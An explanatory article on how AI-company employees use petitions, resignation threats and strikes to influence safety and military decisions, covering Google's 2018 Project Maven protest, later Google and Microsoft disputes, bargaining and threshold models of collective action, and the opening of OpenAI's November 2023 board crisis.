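# Employee collective action and AI developers' safety decisions

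## How staff can put pressure on an AI company

Employee collective action at AI developers is any step that staff take together, from a signed letter to a strike, to change what their employer builds, sells or discloses. AI developers are companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (which owns Google DeepMind) and Meta. Most of the disputes concern safety decisions, which are a company's choices about which risks to accept. These include whether to release a model, sell it to an army or let outsiders test it, and who may overrule management on such questions.

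The best-known early case is the 2018 protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Nolan (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, writes that hundreds of Google employees signed an open letter, and that several resigned after the leadership at first held firm. Google then chose not to renew the contract. The journalist Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that in the spring of 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's AI out of classified military work, but Google signed a classified deal with the Pentagon anyway. Whether a company gives way to its staff depends on what they can take away from it and whether management believes they will.

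### What staff can take away

AI researchers' rare skills are the most valuable thing they can withhold. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that competition for the best researchers had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. China has a similar shortage. In 华尔街见闻's 2026 news report *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a headhunter said that only about 200 people in the country can lead large-scale pre-training, the expensive first stage of building a model.

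Those people also have knowledge that isn't recorded in patents. Researchers call it the "recipe": how large to make the model, how to mix the data, which training method to use, and which experiments have already failed. 华尔街见闻 reports that one complete experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing. A rival that hires the right person therefore avoids paying for many failed ones. Some candidates reveal technical details as early as the job interview.

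A company's shares can fall when senior researchers leave. In June 2026 two senior Google researchers left for OpenAI and Anthropic within the same week (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). They were Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, and John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold. The next Monday, shares in Google's parent company fell by nearly 7%, according to dpa-AFX's *Alphabet Shares Fall As AI Talent Departures And Competitive Concerns Weigh* (2026). Curaçao Chronicle's *Alphabet Loses Billions in Market Value* reported a fall of more than 5%, worth between $225 billion and $270 billion. The fall is a poor estimate of what the two scientists are worth, since investors were also worried about Google's position against its rivals. Still, a board that has seen its company's shares fall like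 this will take the next rumour of departures seriously.

The effects on recruitment and reputation are harder to measure. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep top researchers. The companies also let these researchers post freely on X, so an internal quarrel can reach a large public audience within hours. But only a small number of people have skills so scarce that their departure would delay a model. A letter with twenty names may include most of them, while one with several hundred names from across a very large company may include few.

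### Exit, voice and the forms of action

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard description of the choice that unhappy staff face. A member or customer of a failing organisation can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. An objection carries more weight when the person making it could leave, but leaving ends the objection, and the people who care most about the problem are often the first to go.

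Hirschman wrote largely about firms and their customers, and *Hirschman and Voice*, a chapter on the use of his terms in the study of employment, advises care in applying them to the workplace. Scholars widely accept that firms try to respond when customers' preferences change, but they do not agree that employers respond to staff in the same way, so the balance of power needs closer study. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee's account, illustrates the difficulty staff can have in influencing an employer. The writer drafted a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms for military work and sent it to Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's chief executive. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, where it stayed until Google signed a deal without it. Experts in military and surveillance law had praised the proposal, but Google lost very little by ignoring it.

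The usual forms of action differ in what they cost each side.

| Form of action | Cost to the employee | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Internal petition | Low: managers may remember who signed | Low: management time and the risk of a leak |
| Public letter | Moderate: the name is public and reprisal is possible | Moderate: harm to reputation and hiring, little lost work |
| One resignation | High: salary, unvested shares, perhaps a visa | Low, unless the person is very hard to replace |
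| Mass threat to leave | Low at first, as high as resignation if staff carry it out | Potentially the highest: whole teams gone at once |
| Strike | High: lost pay and possibly the job | High, for as long as the strike lasts |

An employee who resigns alone usually loses a lot and puts little pressure on the company, which can hire someone else. *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a researcher who joins a company for its safety promises and sees it break them. One person's threat to quit is unlikely to change the company's course, and if the researcher makes the threat and then stays, the next one is less convincing. A mass threat is far stronger and easy to make, but carrying it out is expensive, especially for people with unvested shares, which employees forfeit if they leave before a set date.

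Strikes have a particular weakness in the United States. According to the same post, the Supreme Court's decision in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* lets employers hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over economic terms. Those strikers go on a priority list for rehiring, but only workers who strike against an unfair labour practice have a right to their jobs back. US law also requires employers to bargain over pay, hours and other conditions of employment, but a decision to release a model does not fit easily into those categories. Supervisors are excluded from the bargaining unit, though one reader of the post replied that leading a team does not by itself make someone a supervisor.

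Lovely, citing the *Guardian*, reports that staff at Google DeepMind in London have discussed a milder version, a "research strike", in which employees keep making small updates but hold back work that would significantly improve products such as Gemini. Managers would struggle to identify the participants, which lowers the risk to each of them. But slow research has many ordinary causes, so the strike would be a weak signal unless someone announced it.

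### When management gives way

A simple inequality brings these costs together. Management yields when

pL + R > C

Here p is how likely management thinks staff are to carry out their threat, and L is the loss to the company if they do. R is the damage that refusing does to the company's reputation and hiring even if everyone stays. C is the harm to the company from yielding, including the precedent it sets, because staff who have won once may well ask again.

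Under the same condition, p must exceed (C − R)/L. If R is larger than C, the company yields to bad publicity alone. If L is smaller than C − R, it will not yield even if it is certain that staff will walk out. Since p is the company's belief about how likely a walkout is, a bluff it believes can succeed when a sincere threat it doubts would fail.

Suppose 150 researchers threaten to leave unless their employer drops a military contract (all figures here are invented). Dropping it would cost $200 million in profit, and management estimates that the precedent would cost another $100 million, so the total cost of dropping it, C, is $300 million. Refusing would do $100 million of damage to reputation and hiring. If the researchers left, the next model would be late and the company would lose $2 billion. Management thinks there is a 5% chance that they would actually leave.

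| Situation (invented figures, $ million) | p | L | pL + R | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat alone | 5% | 2,000 | 200 | 300 | Refuses |
| A rival offers all of them jobs | 20% | 2,000 | 500 | 300 | Yields |
| The same offer, but the company has replacements | 20% | 500 | 200 | 300 | Refuses |

The rival's offer improves the researchers' outside option, which is what they can fall back on if they reach no agreement. They would now lose little by leaving, so management raises its estimate of p. A replacement workforce improves the company's own outside option and lowers L. In the first two rows, a 10% chance of a walkout would be enough to force a concession, but in the last row it would take a 40% chance. Software that could do the researchers' work would lower L in the same way.

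Management can also change these quantities. Lovely, citing a *New York Times* report, writes that DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017. Google raised pay and share awards for the founders and their staff, which lowered p in the inequality, and they stayed. Dismissals make protest riskier for the employees who remain. Google fired 50 employees in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government.

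The condition is a rough guide, since no management knows these numbers and executives seldom agree on them. It also doesn't settle who deserves credit when a company changes course. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees also told Curi that they had helped to move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. But sources close to the companies said that executives were also responding to a political backlash and to public attention to safety incidents. Both accounts can be true. Once some regulation looks inevitable, a company loses less by giving up the fight against it, so a modest push from staff may be enough.

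### Why few people want to sign first

Each employee decides separately whether to join a collective action, and the risk to each depends on how many others have already joined, because a company can dismiss three employees much more easily than three hundred. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) built a theory of such situations in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he listed strikes among the theory's applications and expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

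His best-known example has 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts alone, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, only the instigator acts, because nobody else is willing to be second.

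Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have joined by step t. Then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops where F(r) = r. Even when thresholds follow a normal distribution, small changes in that distribution can greatly change how many people join. With 100 people and an average threshold of 25, the number who join rises gradually to about six as the standard deviation increases towards roughly 12.2. Just above that value, nearly everyone joins.

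Chance alone can have a similar effect. Granovetter imagined many crowds of 100 people, each drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. In 37% of the crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody acts. In another 14%, one person acts but nobody has a threshold of 1, so nobody follows. About half of the crowds therefore produce one participant or none, though all come from the same population. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". If 30 people sign a letter at one company and 600 sign at another, the gap is weak evidence that opinion differs between the companies.

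Many AI researchers have good reasons for a high threshold for joining collective action. Roughly two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States studied abroad, according to *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a LessWrong proposal from May 2026. Researchers on H-1B work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. Organisers can make joining easier in several ways.

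A public count lets everyone see the same total, whereas people normally see only what their colleagues do. In Granovetter's simulations, when friends had more influence than strangers, a crowd with evenly spread thresholds for joining most often stopped at one person instead of the expected 100. But a count does not help if no one else is willing to join at the current total, and if the total stays at one, everyone can see that the effort has failed.

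Anonymous signing lowers thresholds by reducing the risk of reprisal. But management cannot tell whether the hidden names belong to people it needs, or whether those people would act, so it may lower its estimates of both p and L. *What if AI safety employees unionised* suggests a compromise for staff who agree in advance to resign if the company crosses a stated line. A third party would check the signatures, keep the names confidential and report only the number to the employer. The post concedes that the wording of the line would be critical, because a company's best response is to look for loopholes.

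A conditional pledge goes further by removing the need for anyone to be first. Each person promises to act only if at least N people make the same promise. If N is set at 50 in the crowd that stalled at one, everyone with a threshold of 49 or less can sign safely, since the pledge binds them only if 49 others act too. There are exactly 50 such people, so the pledge takes effect, and seeing them act brings in the rest. But if one of the 50 declines, the pledge does not take effect, so an organiser has to guess N well.

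*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applies the idea to whole companies. Signers would stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each leading developer signed. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would publish running totals for each company, with company names disguised, and reveal the signers only once the condition was met. The proposal lists seven developers, two of them Chinese, and all seven must reach N, so the most reluctant workforce can block the rest. Verification is also unsolved, because the site must confirm where each signer works without alerting the employer, and the proposal's author doubts that anyone can authenticate a work email address at zero risk.

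### Pressure in either direction

Neither the inequality nor the threshold model accounts for whether the staff's demand has merit. L measures the company's loss, not the effect on the public, and it is largest for the people who do most to make models more capable, some of whom may want to go faster. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* considers a developer that stops advancing its models for safety reasons. Staff who object could break the pause from inside or take their skills to a competitor, and if many would be angry, the company has a strong reason never to pause. The post therefore recommends that developers find ways to keep those employees content during a pause. OpenAI's staff used the same kind of leverage in November 2023, when they threatened to leave unless the board reversed its dismissal of the chief executive, although that board existed to hold the company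 to its mission.

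## 2018: Google staff protest against Project Maven, and what Google did next

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The project's first task was to build software that would label vehicles, people and other objects in the footage. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, an article by Conger and Cameron published in March 2018, was the first public report of Google's part in the project. It reported that the initial goal was to detect up to 38 categories of object, and that Maven let the Pentagon track individuals as they came and went.

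The early software was poor. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of Maven, Kraus (2026) writes that special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. It later helped them somewhat, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. But more than half of the software's detections were still wrong.

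Google joined the project in September 2017 through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, on terms that prevented press releases without mutual consent. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes emails in which executives debated whether to announce the deal. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned that military AI would be "red meat to the media". Aileen Black, who worked in defence sales, expected the news to get out eventually and asked whether Google should release it on its own terms. Google did not announce the deal, and staff found out in late February 2018, when someone shared information about the project on an internal mailing list. The press had the story within about a week.

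How much the contract was worth depended on who was speaking and to whom.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million | Diane Greene, head of Google Cloud, to staff in 2018 | The contract, which she described as "only" this size |
| $15 million | Black, in an internal email of September 2017 | Google's share over the first 18 months |
| $25–30 million | The same email | The whole deal, including other firms' shares |
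| $250 million a year | The same email | Expected spending once the programme had grown |
| $10 billion over 10 years | The Pentagon's planned budget for JEDI, a separate cloud-computing contract | Work that Google also wanted, and that Black linked to Maven |

The Intercept took the $250 million to be revenue that Google expected. Black's wording is less clear, and she may have meant the Pentagon's total budget for the programme. Either way, the sales team saw Maven as a way into a much larger business, which staff could not have guessed from Greene's figure.

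Google publicly defended its role by saying that it supplied open-source software for use on unclassified data, that the software flagged images for a human to review, and that it was for "non-offensive uses only". This left out some of its work. According to an internal timeline obtained by The Intercept, a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product, and engineers kept working with the military to improve it.

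### From the letter to the announcement

On 4 April 2018, Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai. The employees demanded that Google cancel the project immediately, and that it write, publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (reprinted in South Asia Citizens Wire, *We believe that Google should not be in the business of war*, 2018). For much of their case, they argued that the contract endangered Google's reputation and its users' trust.

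A company spokesman replied that most people had signed before Google had a chance to explain the work, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. But the number of signatures had grown to nearly 4,000 by mid-May, so several hundred people signed after hearing management's explanation.

Greene and others in management responded to the objections by holding several debates, with speakers for and against Maven, and told staff to expect an ethics policy within a few weeks. In mid-May Gizmodo reported that the policy had still not appeared and that about a dozen employees were resigning. These were the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. "The strongest possible statement I could take against this was to leave," one of the employees said. Some of those leaving thought that people, not algorithms, should do work that could lead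 to killing. Others complained that executives had become secretive and had stopped listening, or objected to unrelated decisions such as Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference. They collected their reasons in a document that colleagues could read.

Academics also wrote to Google's leaders. The *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) repeated the demand that Google end the contract and asked it to support a ban on autonomous weapons. It argued that Google was supplying engineering expertise as well as free software, and that commanders would be tempted to reduce human review once they trusted the labels. The letter had more than 700 signatures by the start of June and 1,179 by 25 June.

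On Friday 1 June, Greene told the cloud division at its weekly meeting that the contract would lapse in March 2019. "There will be no follow-on to Maven," she said, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). By then, the number of signatures had passed 4,000.

### Why about 5% of the staff was enough

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 85,050 employees at the end of March 2018. The first 3,100 signers were 3.6% of that workforce, and 4,000 signers were 4.7%. Newser's *3K Google Workers Sign Letter to CEO Over Pentagon Work* (2018) put the first group at "not quite 5%", which implies a smaller workforce and may be based on an older headcount. The dozen employees who resigned were about one in 7,000.

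So few people left that a mass walkout cannot have looked likely. But bad publicity alone can be enough to make a company give way when it has little money to lose, as Google did with Maven. Google's $15 million over 18 months comes to $10 million a year, when Alphabet's annual revenue was about $111 billion. Even $250 million a year would have been about 0.2% of revenue.

The damage from keeping the contract was harder to measure, but executives had worried about it from the start. In a September 2017 email, Li warned of harm to the positive image that Google Cloud had built around AI. An employee who resigned told Gizmodo in May 2018 that they could no longer in good faith recommend working at Google. Google also recruits students taught by academics like the signers, who included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Terry Winograd, who had supervised Google's co-founder Larry Page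 at Stanford.

Greene gave much the same explanation, according to an account of the meeting quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). She said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had made the original decision when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. She also reminded staff that it had always been an 18-month contract, which made the decision sound routine. But the sales team had expected the work to grow, so the protest very probably changed the outcome. It is harder to separate the staff's influence from that of the press, because the press learned of the contract from staff.

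The signers' jobs mattered as well as their number. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's data from everyone else's. The nine were about 0.01% of Google's workforce, but management postponed the feature, which Google needed to compete for sensitive military work.

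The 95% of employees who did not sign the letter did not necessarily support the contract. Some had never heard of it, some approved of it, and others may have agreed with the letter but waited to see who else would sign.

### What Google gave up and what it kept

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement. The document set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of technology that the company would not design or deploy:

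- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google said in the same document that it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

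This was less than staff had asked for. Google kept working on Maven for nine more months, though they wanted it cancelled at once, and it ruled out a narrower class of products than the "warfare technology" they wanted it never to build. The rules might even have allowed Maven, since Google had always described it as a non-offensive tool for labelling images. Google would also judge for itself whether a project broke the rules, and it could rewrite them at any time.

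The principles seemed to restrain Google at first. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for the JEDI contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit them. It also said that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. Google therefore had little chance of winning and lost little by citing its principles.

Shortly before the Maven contract expired, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff by email that an unnamed technology company would take over Google's AI work on the project. In the email, which The Intercept (2019) obtained, Walker said the new company would rent Google's ordinary cloud servers for some of the work. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved this.

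### Who took Maven over

The Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers. Gray (2018) noted in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* that more than 100 companies had attended a Maven industry event in October 2017. Current and former officials told the Center for Public Integrity that more than a dozen large defence firms offered to take Google's place after it withdrew.

Google's algorithms also remained in use after its contract ended. Kraus writes that the Maven team kept them running, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work.

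The main beneficiary was Palantir, a data-analysis company co-founded by the investor Peter Thiel. Palantir began building a display platform for Maven in 2018, while Google was still under contract, so The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven, the military AI program* (2019) oversimplified a little in presenting the company as filling the gap that Google had left. Google's software found objects in video, and Palantir's platform put them on a map alongside other intelligence. The platform became the Maven Smart System, and one person who worked on the project told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life" when its Pentagon business was fading.

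In May 2024 the US Army awarded Palantir $480 million for the system, according to DefenseScoop's *Palantir lands $480M Army contract for Maven artificial intelligence tech* (2024). That is 32 times what Google expected from its first 18 months on Maven, though Palantir's contract is for a much broader product. A year later the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

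According to CSIS, the system's computer-vision models mark possible targets in live satellite or drone video with a yellow box. A user selects one, compares nearby weapons and aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack, and watches the result on the same screen. In US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using the system matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000. The Pentagon later added large language models, at first only Anthropic's Claude, so analysts can ask questions about the data in ordinary English.

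The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before. One of that day's strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The military's intelligence record did not reflect changes to the site, according to Chennamkulath (2026), in *Explained| How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, summarising a Bloomberg report, says that 123 children were killed and that Pentagon investigators identified faulty intelligence, out-of-date images and excessive reliance on Maven as contributing factors. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*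 (September 2026).

Google's refusal therefore did not stop the military use of AI that its staff had objected to. The work moved to other companies and became far larger, and people now use the system to choose and order strikes, as many of the protesters had feared. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, predicted in 2018 that the military would use AI whether or not engineers refused to work on Maven. He argued that without the best engineers, it would pay less capable people to build a worse product, which could get people killed.

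But the protest probably slowed Maven. Kraus calls it a major setback, and at least one member of the Maven team agreed. In 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, a US drone strike carried out without Maven's help killed ten civilians. The team member wrote that the civilians would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Nobody can check that claim, but it suggests that people inside the project thought Google's departure had slowed their work.

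The protest also affected Pentagon policy. An internal memo of June 2018 warned that the department had "stumbled unprepared" into a contest over how the public saw its work. Officials then asked an advisory board to draft ethical principles for military AI and to hear from critics, partly because the United States, unlike China, could not conscript its experts. The Pentagon adopted five such principles in February 2020, but they did not prevent the failures at Minab.

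The Pentagon could also replace Google easily on Maven, because Google's contribution relied on open-source software and several rivals could do similar work. A refusal matters more when the supplier is hard to replace. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026, Claude was the only large language model in the Maven Smart System. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, admitted that "it wasn't like I could just turn on a few other models". Even so, he was describing a delay, and other developers had already agreed to supply classified networks.

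The staff letter was mainly about Google's own conduct. Its signers wrote that Google should not be in the business of war, and for several years the company largely stayed out of it. Signers who did not want to build tools for war themselves got much of what they wanted, but those who hoped nobody would build them did not.

### How Google became harder to move

The next large protest by Google staff came five months later. On 25 October 2018 the *New York Times* reported that Google had paid Andy Rubin, the creator of Android, $90 million when he left in 2014, although it had found a sexual misconduct complaint against him credible. Rubin denied the allegation. On 1 November about 20,000 employees in some 50 cities walked out, according to the organisers. That was about a fifth of the workforce, more than four times the share that had signed the Maven letter.

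The walkout's organisers wanted an end to forced arbitration, which sends employees' complaints to a private process instead of a court. They also asked for a public report on harassment, action on unequal pay, and an employee representative on the board. Within a week Google dropped forced arbitration for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault, and in 2019 it extended this to all disputes with employees. It did not give staff a seat on the board. The walkout had five times as many participants as the Maven letter, but a board seat would have given staff a share of control over the company, which mattered much more to management than one small contract.

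Relations worsened in 2019. Two of the walkout's organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, said that Google had retaliated by changing their jobs. Google denied it, and both women left within months. In August the company issued guidelines that discouraged staff from disruptive arguments about politics at work. In November it dismissed four employees who had been active in protests, including one against its work for the US border agency. Google said they had broken its data-security rules by searching for and sharing documents they did not need for their jobs. The four said the company was punishing them for organising. A year later the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, issued a complaint accusing Google of unlawfully monitoring and dismissing workers.

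The next dispute was about AI research. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, had co-written a paper about the risks of large language models. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying and asked who had made that decision. In December 2020 Google told her it accepted her resignation, but Gebru said Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and had not gone through review in time.

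About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 outsiders signed a petition asking the company to explain the decision and commit to research integrity. Pichai apologised that the episode had led some staff to question their place at Google, and promised a review. The company later changed some procedures, including how it handled senior staff departures. But Gebru did not return, and in February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. The petition had two-thirds as many employee signers as the Maven letter and much less effect. Management could drop Maven by letting a contract run out, but giving way to the petition would have meant letting researchers publish criticism of a technology that was becoming central to Google's business.

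Meanwhile, it became harder for employees to find one another. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told *Fortune* that Google responded to the protest by cracking down on internal communication, closing many of its mailing lists and its internal social network. News of Maven had first spread on such a list. Without these lists, employees who would join a protest only if enough others did cannot easily find out how many others would. Nolan also blamed layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry, which have made technology workers less secure in their jobs.

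By 2024 management was reacting much faster. Google and Amazon had signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, in 2021. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to demand that Google withdraw from the contract. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees that week (Fortune, 2024), and the total later reached about 50.

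Google said that the protesters had taken over offices and physically prevented colleagues from working. The organisers said that some of those dismissed had not taken part in the sit-ins. Google also said that Nimbus was for ordinary government ministries and did not cover highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Pichai told staff that the office was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". The contract continued. Google had not dismissed anyone for signing the Maven letter in 2018, but its different response in 2024 is partly explained by the protesters' tactics, since a sit-in is more disruptive than a petition.

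### Google drops the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025, about six years and eight months after publishing its AI Principles, Google revised them. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision removed the list of things Google would not build, which had included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis gave management's reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that since 2018 AI had grown from a specialised research subject into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks that companies could follow. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI. They believed that democracies should lead, and that companies sharing their values should help to support national security.

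The argument about general-purpose technology has some merit. Google could decline to build a drone-video labeller for the Pentagon, but a model like Gemini can summarise an intelligence report as easily as a sales report, so a rule about a product's "principal purpose" gives little guidance on how such a model may be used. The competition argument is a reason for working with armed forces, but it does not explain why Google needed to drop every fixed limit on that work, since it could have kept a narrower ban.

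Google still says that it will follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and that it will assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. This assessment replaces the old text's prohibition. An employee who could once object that a project was a weapon now has to argue that managers weighed its risks and benefits wrongly, often without seeing the information they used. Google signed its 2026 classified deal with the Pentagon under the new text.

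### Microsoft's limits on an Israeli military unit

Microsoft made a different decision a few months later. Employees in a group called No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud service, had campaigned since 2024 against the company's work for the Israeli military. They circulated petitions, interrupted company events and held a vigil, and Microsoft fired several of the employees. In May 2025 the company said its reviews had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza.

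On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. Later that month protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company dismissed more employees. On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report and had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

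Smith thanked the *Guardian* for its reporting and gave the protesters no credit. The timing partly supports him, since more than a year of protest had not produced this result and the article led to it in seven weeks. But the campaign had already drawn attention to the contracts and made it harder for Microsoft to treat the report as an isolated complaint. Microsoft's terms of service also helped, because they forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. Once it had evidence, management could present its decision as enforcing a contract rather than giving in to protest.

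Microsoft gave up little revenue. It kept its other business with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity work, much as Google had kept its other military work in 2018. The surveillance may have continued. The *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the recordings to Amazon's cloud.

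## November 2023: OpenAI staff threaten to leave and the board gives way

The protesters at Google and Microsoft were a minority of the staff, and they wanted management to give up particular contracts. In November 2023, by contrast, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the company's directors resigned and brought back the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the board had just dismissed. On the fifth day of the crisis, the board agreed to his return.

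### A nonprofit board in control of a company

Altman, Elon Musk and nine others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company to raise money, capped investors' profits, and left the nonprofit's board in charge. Microsoft had pledged $13 billion by late 2023 but had no seat on the board.

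In its statement announcing Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said that most of its directors were independent, that the independent directors held no shares, and that the board's "fundamental governance responsibility" was to advance the company's mission. Hetzner (2023) reported in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* that investors had signed the same undertaking as employees, which put the founding charter ahead of some or all of their financial stake. The board could dismiss the chief executive, and under the bylaws a majority of directors could remove any other director without warning.

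OpenAI's governance structure was meant to let directors with nothing to gain from faster growth stop a chief executive who put growth ahead of the mission. But the directors had much less influence over the staff, who worked for Altman every day and owned claims on the company's future profits.

By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

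Sutskever started the move against Altman. In October 2025 he was deposed in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it was not feasible until several directors had left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the request of the three independent directors, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, and sent it to them as a disappearing email. Sutskever said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

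### From the dismissal to the agreement

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it and that it no longer had confidence in him. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman but asked him to stay as president. Brockman resigned within hours, and so did three senior researchers, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

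On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the dismissal did not result from "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". Fortune (2023) relayed reports that Altman and Brockman were already pitching a new company to investors. Altman was running what he later called a "sort of government-in-exile" from his house in San Francisco.

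At a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever, who recalled the exchange in his deposition, said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his answer at the time was "definitely 'No'".

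That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was unhappy about it, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. He did not know which side had proposed it. The talks ended very quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

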